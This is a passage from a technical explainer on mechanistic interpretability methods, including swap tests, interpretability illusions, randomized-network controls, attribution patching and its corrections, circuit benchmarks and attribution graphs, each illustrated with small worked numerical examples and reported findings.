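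However, allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, but know of no causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model. They suggest that linear maps may suit networks because later layers can easily read information stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma, because linear maps may miss information a network has stored and non-linear maps may seem to find information it hasn't. They recommend deciding case by case.

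Linear maps can also support a false hypothesis. Take network D with the unused third unit that made a probe misleading, and scale that unit up to

u = 10(x₁ + x₂).

The hypothesis that the network adds neighbouring pairs is still false, but it passes a swap test along the direction (0.05, 0.05, 0.9975), which lies almost entirely along u. With base (3, 4, 5, 2) and source (1, 1, 1, 1), the swap changes the units from 8, 6 and 70 to about 5.48, 3.48 and 19.75. The output is 8.96, and the hypothesis predicts 9. For digits from 0 to 9, the rounded output matches the hypothesis's prediction for every base and source.

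Swapping a single direction in a rotated space was enough to produce a misleading success, and testing on new inputs would not expose the error. The swap takes information from a unit the network does not use and writes it into units it does use.

### Swapping through an unused pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a closely related problem called an interpretability illusion. It requires two directions in a layer. The activation along the first differs between the base and the source but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is normally inactive. Swapping the activation along a mixture of the two can use the difference along the first to activate the second.

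Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden units are H₁ = x, H₂ = 0 and H₃ = x. Its output is 2H₂ + H₃, so the signal normally passes through H₃ alone. The table shows a swap from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1.

| Run | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with H₃ swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, swapped along an equal mixture of H₁ and H₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

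Both swaps produce the source's output, but the mixture does so only by setting H₂ to 2, a value H₂ never has in an ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the same kind of sentence about giving. Distributed alignment search found a direction that seemed to encode the position of a name. The direction was in an MLP layer, a part of a transformer that processes each word separately. An earlier analysis of the model had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common in MLP layers, because many directions in them have no effect once the next weights are applied. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. They trust this second direction more because further experiments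 on the mechanism confirmed its role.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues compare the full swap with a swap along only the part of the direction that the next weights can read, and they suspect an illusion if the second effect is much smaller. Wu and colleagues apply this check to H₃ in the copying network, the direction that everyone agrees is right. Swapping along its readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check flags the right direction as a suspected illusion.

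The same calculation for the mixture gives 2.6, so the check rates the wrong direction above the right one. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation also rescales the readable part to length 1, and they expect this to make the problem worse. In this network, both directions give 5 after rescaling, so the check can't distinguish them.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The model did the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time, but the interchange intervention accuracy in the MLP layers was at most 4.2 per cent, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and that preference can fall a long way before the answer changes.

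This criticism weakens the GPT-2 example but not the copying network, where the misleading swap succeeds completely. Wu and colleagues suggest that the copying network can also be described as computing x − x + x, with two copies that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that a network could contain such pairs, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains them. Either description allows someone to control the output, but H₂ plays no part in how the network produces its ordinary outputs, because it is always 0 when it does so.

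We can tell the two directions apart by fixing H₁ at 0 in every run. The network's ordinary outputs stay the same and swapping H₃ still works, but swapping along the mixture now does nothing. The same test exposes the false result for network D, where fixing u leaves the sums unchanged but stops the swap from working. This test is harder to apply in a real MLP layer, because the ignored directions usually run across many units.

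### Several explanations for one network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study of 2009. The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it ran a great many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability research makes similar mistakes, and distinguishes four ways in which a finding can fail:

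- *Estimation error*: the result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when researchers look for a variable in single neurons but the network spreads it over several.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim*: for example, a probe shows that information is present and the researcher reports that the network uses it.

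The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems. It can come from underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, or from overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms, each of which can produce the behaviour on its own.

In a simple case of overdetermination, an input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we keep A and set B to 0, the output is still right for every input, and the same is true if we keep B and set A to 0. "The network uses A" and "the network uses B" therefore both pass this test, and we can't choose between them by preferring the smallest explanation. We can rule out both with swaps. If X is 0 and we give A the value it has when X is 1, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation with only B. Giving B that value instead contradicts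 the explanation with only A, so only the explanation with both units remains.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such targeted interventions to address overdetermination, and a narrower range of permitted explanations to address underspecification. It associates underspecification mainly with probes and attribution scores, and overdetermination mainly with causal methods. The theorem about alignment maps concerns a causal method, but the problem is closer to underspecification because it comes from the freedom of the map rather than from spare mechanisms in the network. Restricting the map is therefore the more direct remedy.

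A swap test can distinguish networks A and B, which no number of saliency maps can do, but it may give two algorithms the same high score on a single network. More varied swaps or a more restricted mapping between algorithm and network can reduce that ambiguity.

### Randomized networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole analysis again on randomized versions of the network, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. If B is the number of randomized networks, then

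p = (1 + the number that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If all 20 reached 100 per cent accuracy, as the random Pythia models did with non-linear maps, the p-value would be 1 no matter how well the trained model did.

The paper applied this test to probes. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing in every layer of BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of the model. Among probes for parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did. The test shows what training has added, so a layer can fail it and still contain the information, much of which is already present in the words' embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

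Full randomization is a weak control, as the paper acknowledges. Other controls include randomizing one block of layers, shuffling the labels and using a partly trained model. None of these shows which of two rival algorithms a trained network uses. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, both algorithms fitted the trained networks almost perfectly when the map was non-linear, so a comparison with random networks could not have shown which one the trained networks used.

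### Matching safeguards to failures

| Possible failure | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The map has memorized its training swaps | Test it on names or objects that were absent from training | A false hypothesis may also hold for new inputs, as with network D |
| The map does the computation itself | Limit its capacity, and run the same search on randomized networks | A limited map may miss information stored in a more complicated form |
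| The swap activates an unused pathway | Fix or silence the suspected component in ordinary runs | Backup pathways may hide the role of a component that matters |
| Several algorithms fit | Give rival algorithms equally flexible maps, and use swaps for which their predictions differ | Nobody may have thought of the right algorithm |

Suppose a rotation finds a direction for "red breast" in the bird classifier. Its swaps succeed 95 per cent of the time on species that were absent from training, while the best of 20 randomized networks reaches 60 per cent. That gives p = 0.048, which suggests that the direction reflects something the network learned. But if every source photograph showed a bird, the direction might represent "large red patch" instead. Inserting the activation from a photograph of a fire engine, as suggested earlier for colour, would distinguish the two, because the robin score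 should rise only if the direction represents large red patches in general.

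## Using gradients to score internal components

The swap tests described so far began with a unit, layer or direction that researchers already suspected. In a large language model, the component they want could be almost anywhere. Testing every component would take a separate run for each one on every pair of inputs, and *AtP* (2024) points out that a state-of-the-art model may have billions of components. To narrow the search, researchers have applied the mathematics of saliency maps to activations instead of pixels.

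### Estimating a swap from a gradient

Let M be a measure of the output, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Berlin". A component has activation a on the base input and a′ on the source input, so a swap changes the measure by M(a′) − M(a). If the change is small, M is close to a straight line whose slope is the gradient, and

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a, evaluated at a.

This estimate is called attribution patching. It resembles gradient times input, but uses an activation in place of the pixel and the source's activation as the reference point. If a component consists of many numbers, we add up the products. One forward pass on each of the two inputs gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so three passes are enough to score every component in the network.

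The estimate is right for Network C, which adds its two hidden units. Its first unit is 7 on the base input and 2 on the source, and the gradient is 1. The estimate is therefore (2 − 7) × 1 = −5, and the swap lowers the output by 5, from 14 to 9.

Saturation makes the estimate wrong, so the same component can look irrelevant or too important depending on the direction of the swap. In the earlier example, now written M(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), a swap from a = 2 to a = 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the estimate is 0. If we exchange base and source, the gradient at 0 is 1 and the estimate is 2, twice the true effect of 1.

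Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the curvature of M. With δ = a′ − a, the true effect is

δ × M′(a) + ½ × δ² × M″(a) + a remainder,

and attribution patching keeps only the first term. Take M(a) = 2a − a², with a = 1 on the base and 0 on the source. The gradient is 0, so the first term is 0. The second derivative is −2, so the second term is −1, which is the whole effect. In the ReLU example the second derivative is 0 at both points, and the correction adds nothing. It works only if the network is smooth, as most parts of a transformer are.

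The relevant curvature comes from the layers after the component. When Zhang and Wang corrected neurons using only the curvature of each neuron's own nonlinear function, the error exceeded 750 per cent, which was worse than with no correction.

A remedy that needs less computation is to use the gradient halfway between the two activations. For 2a − a², the gradient at 0.5 is 1, and multiplying it by the change in activation, −1, gives the correct effect, −1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that midpoint gradients came close to the true effect of swapping a model's whole state at the position where it gives its answer. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path between the activations, which gives the exact effect, as shown earlier.

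### How close the estimates come

Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows four of their fourteen combinations of model and task. The "names" task uses the sentences about giving from the earlier swap tests.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order correction | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
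|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow to run |

Across all fourteen, plain attribution patching had errors of 7 to 69 per cent. The single correction made the estimates for Pythia worse because the activations changed too much for one step. The results on facts are harder to explain. Integrated gradients should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, so a 41 per cent error after ten steps suggests that the output changes abruptly along the path, or that the estimates and the swaps differ in some other way.

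Errors of this size can hide an important component. GPT-2's attention layers are made of units called attention heads, which move information between words. One head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true swaps but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

Attribution patching estimates can closely match the effects of swaps in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two in two models that control robots. In one, the correlation was 0.946. In the other, attribution patching predicted that a type of change the paper calls directional would have the largest positive effect, but the swaps showed a negative effect.

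Swapping a few components exactly helps to correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They swap a small sample of components, with scores ranging from high to low, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to swap only the highest-scoring components. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. On a task about facts, corrections learned on earlier prompts removed 75 to 79 per cent of the error in estimates of average effects.

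### Relevance instead of gradients

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. The main difference is that the backward pass treats some quantities as constants, including the number a transformer divides its activations by to keep them at a standard size.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose a layer divides a pair of numbers by the pair's length, and the output is the first number of the result. Replacing the base pair (1, 0) with the source pair (0, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0. Both gradients are 0 at (1, 0), so attribution patching estimates no effect. If we treat the length as a constant 1, the coefficients are 1 and 0, and the estimate is −1, the correct change. The rule works here because the two pairs have the same length. If the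 source were (3, 0), the output would stay at 1, but the rule would give an estimate of 2.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with true swaps on 100 sentence pairs from the names task. Each cell below gives the correlation with the swaps, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
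| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models, but it matched the swaps much less closely in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Estimates can also correlate highly with the swaps and still be the wrong size, since doubling every estimate would not change the correlation. RelP still fails on the ReLU example above, because relevance propagation treats a ReLU the same way the gradient does.

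### Scoring connections

To learn how components work together, researchers also score the connections (edges) between them. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient of M with respect to the receiving component's input. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from node attribution patching, which scores whole components.

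Suppose a unit u feeds a second unit v = ReLU(u − 1), and the output is u + v. On the base, u is 2, v is 1 and the output is 3. On the source, u is 0. For the edge from u to v, the estimate is (0 − 2) × 1 = −2. The true effect is −1, because changing only what v receives lowers v to 0 and the output to 2. The integrated-gradients version gives the correct estimate. As the signal falls from 2 to 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½ and the estimate is (0 − 2) × ½ = −1.

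Overestimates like this also occur in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that edge scores correlated only weakly with the true effects measured by exact swaps (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark asks a different question, which is whether the top-scoring edges form a good circuit, meaning a part of the network that can do the task without the rest. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, keep the top-ranked edges and give all the others their activations from a contrasting input. If m is the difference between the scores of the two possible answers, the circuit's faithfulness is

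f = (m(circuit) − m(no edges kept)) / (m(whole network) − m(no edges kept)).

One measure averages the gap between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is the best result. A second test uses a model built with a known circuit and measures how well each method ranks that circuit's edges above the others. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | GPT-2, names (gap) | Qwen-2.5, names (gap) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (gap) | Known circuit (ranking) |
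|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge swaps | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Same, with integrated gradients between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Same, with integrated gradients between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The version with integrated gradients between inputs did best on average across all models and tasks. Exact swaps did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, since the other methods are meant to estimate their results. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because swapping every edge is slow, and add that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

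The OR function illustrates the second reason. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, swapping just one changes nothing, so both get the lowest scores from exact swaps and are left out of the circuit. Integrated gradients gives each edge half the credit, as it did for the red breast and thin beak. Its scores are further from the true effect of a single swap, but better for choosing a circuit.

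Attention often behaves like an OR, where one of several inputs is enough to produce the output. An attention layer converts its scores for the words into weights that add up to 1. Suppose two words carry the answer and have weights of 0.495 each, while a third carries nothing and has a weight of 0.01. If we remove one of the useful words, the other takes over most of its weight, and the signal falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. The gradient for each useful word's score is only about 0.005. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and introduces GIM, a method whose gradients approximate the effect of changing several attention scores at once. GIM achieved the best results on the benchmark's circuit track at the time. However, in 12 of 13 comparisons, Zhang and Wang found it significantly worse than plain attribution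 patching at estimating the effects of single swaps. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the scores should predict those effects or select a circuit.

### Features instead of neurons

All these methods can also score learned features, which researchers often prefer to neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation.

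Scoring autoencoder features can produce much smaller circuits than scoring neurons. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 100 features to account for most of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But the autoencoders don't reproduce the activations perfectly, so the circuit includes error terms for what they miss. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model's performance, so the circuit depends partly on information that the features don't capture.

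### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoder features to draw a graph of how a language model produces one particular word. They replace the MLP layers with features that can each write to all the later MLP layers. For the prompt in question, they hold three things fixed at the values from the original run:

- the attention weights;
- the numbers by which the model divides its activations;
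- the error terms, which are the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's.

With these fixed, the input to each feature is a sum over its incoming edges. The edge from feature s to feature t has the score

aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the total weight of all the direct paths from s to t. For example, suppose one feature has activation 2 and weight 1.5, another has activation 1 and weight −1, and an error term adds 0.5. The input to t is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The scores add up exactly, as with completeness, but here they do so at every feature and not only at the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses similar graphs, notes that these direct effects are exact but leave out any effect a feature has on the attention weights.

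In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" excite features that promote each word's first letter, which then excite features for writing "DAG".

With the error terms included, the replacement reproduces the original model's output on that prompt. The outputs match by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Without the error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

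Interventions on the original model provide a better check. Ameisen and colleagues reverse the sign of a group of features and observe whether the downstream groups change as the graph predicts. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for a word also suppressed those for its first letter. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

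More systematic tests also gave mixed results. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of silencing the first feature. One layer after an intervention, the replacement and the original changed in fairly similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The checks on individual examples somewhat favor the method, because the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

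Holding attention fixed can leave out the most interesting step. After the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The interventions can't reveal the missing step, since they hold the attention weights fixed too. How much this matters depends on the task. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, fixing the attention weights preserved 90 per cent of the effect of swapping a whole state. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to explain attention weights through interactions between features.

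The transcoder can also shorten the chain of steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained on single layers produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each exciting the next. A transcoder that writes to many layers merged them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it misdescribes the model's mechanism if the model does build up the signal step by step.

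### SHAP scores for features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution scores identify the sparse-autoencoder features that affect a language model's behaviour. They trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe to predict whether a film review was positive from features in the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, then scored how much each feature contributed to the probes' predictions. They then raised the activations of 116 features one at a time and measured how far GPT-2's output shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

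After correction for the number of tests, 6 of the 15 associations between scores and effects remained significant, four for the linear probe and two for the nonlinear one. This count overstates the success, because SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input are mathematically identical for a linear probe, so three of its four results are really one. The significant correlations between the scores and the sizes of the effects were only 0.26 to 0.28, and none of the three methods predicted whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The linear probe's raw weights predicted this direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

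The three methods agreed with one another much more closely for the nonlinear probe, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their agreement was therefore poor evidence that the scores were accurate for GPT-2.

Despite this result, the scores may still describe the probes accurately. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately computed the scores for the probes and measured the effects in GPT-2, and a probe can rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses. But researchers often want to explain the language model, and for that purpose a score computed through a probe is a weak substitute for one computed from the model's own output.

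In a second experiment, the researchers made known changes to sentences. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, the scores ranked the features that had changed above others 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, the scores did so 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a feature played no part in the change.

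### Grouping the contributions of hidden units

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* describes CODEC, a method for finding groups of hidden units that contribute to the output together. The researchers used integrated gradients to score every hidden unit in selected layers of ResNet-50 for its contribution to the top class score, then added up the scores within each channel. Doing this for 50,000 photographs gave a table of channels by photographs for each layer. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on this table, instead of on the activations, and found groups of channels, called modes, whose contributions tend to occur together.

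Gradient scores can separate channels that affect the network's answer from those that are merely active. For example, a channel may respond strongly to a background edge unrelated to the chosen class, and so contribute little to the answer.

To test the modes, the researchers took the two most closely associated with the class "black widow" and silenced the top 2 per cent of channels. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise little besides black widows. Across all 1,000 classes, modes found from contributions were better targets for these interventions than modes found from activations. The approach worked less well on a vision transformer.

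The experiment confirms that the channels matter for the class but doesn't show what they represent. Two modes associated with "violin" highlighted shiny wood and hands in photographs of several classes. People chose these labels by looking at highlighted pictures, as they did with the woodpecker's red spot, and testing the labels would require varying the wood and the hands separately.

### From a ranking to a mechanism

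Suppose attribution patching ranks channel 12 first in the bird classifier, using a photograph of a robin as the base and one of a sparrow as the source. Channel 12 is then a good candidate for a swap. A low rank is less informative because of saturation and backup pathways, so some low-ranked channels are worth swapping too.

The score depends only on how much the channel's activation changes and how strongly the output responds, so a separate test, such as the one with fire engines, is still needed to find out what the channel represents. Features from a sparse autoencoder need such a test too. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features even for two-digit addition, where they could later check every possible input. One feature seemed to represent sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

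Learned features aren't necessarily better than neurons at isolating a variable either. In another part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for the variable that records the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice science question. In Gemma-2, the average interchange intervention accuracy was 76 per cent for distributed alignment search, 63 per cent for selected neurons and 54 per cent for selected sparse-autoencoder features.

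*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that, for claims about structure, researchers often use edge scores to choose which paths to test and then confirm them by intervention. Testing one edge at a time may not be enough. Suppose a "robin" component receives a signal x₁ from a breast detector and x₂ from a beak detector, both equal to 1 on the base input and 0 on the source input. If the component computes x₁x₂, each edge has a score of −1, and swapping either one lowers the output by 1. If it computes x₁ + x₂, the scores and the effects of single swaps are the same. Swapping both edges together distinguishes the two, because the output falls by 1 for the product and by 2 for the sum.
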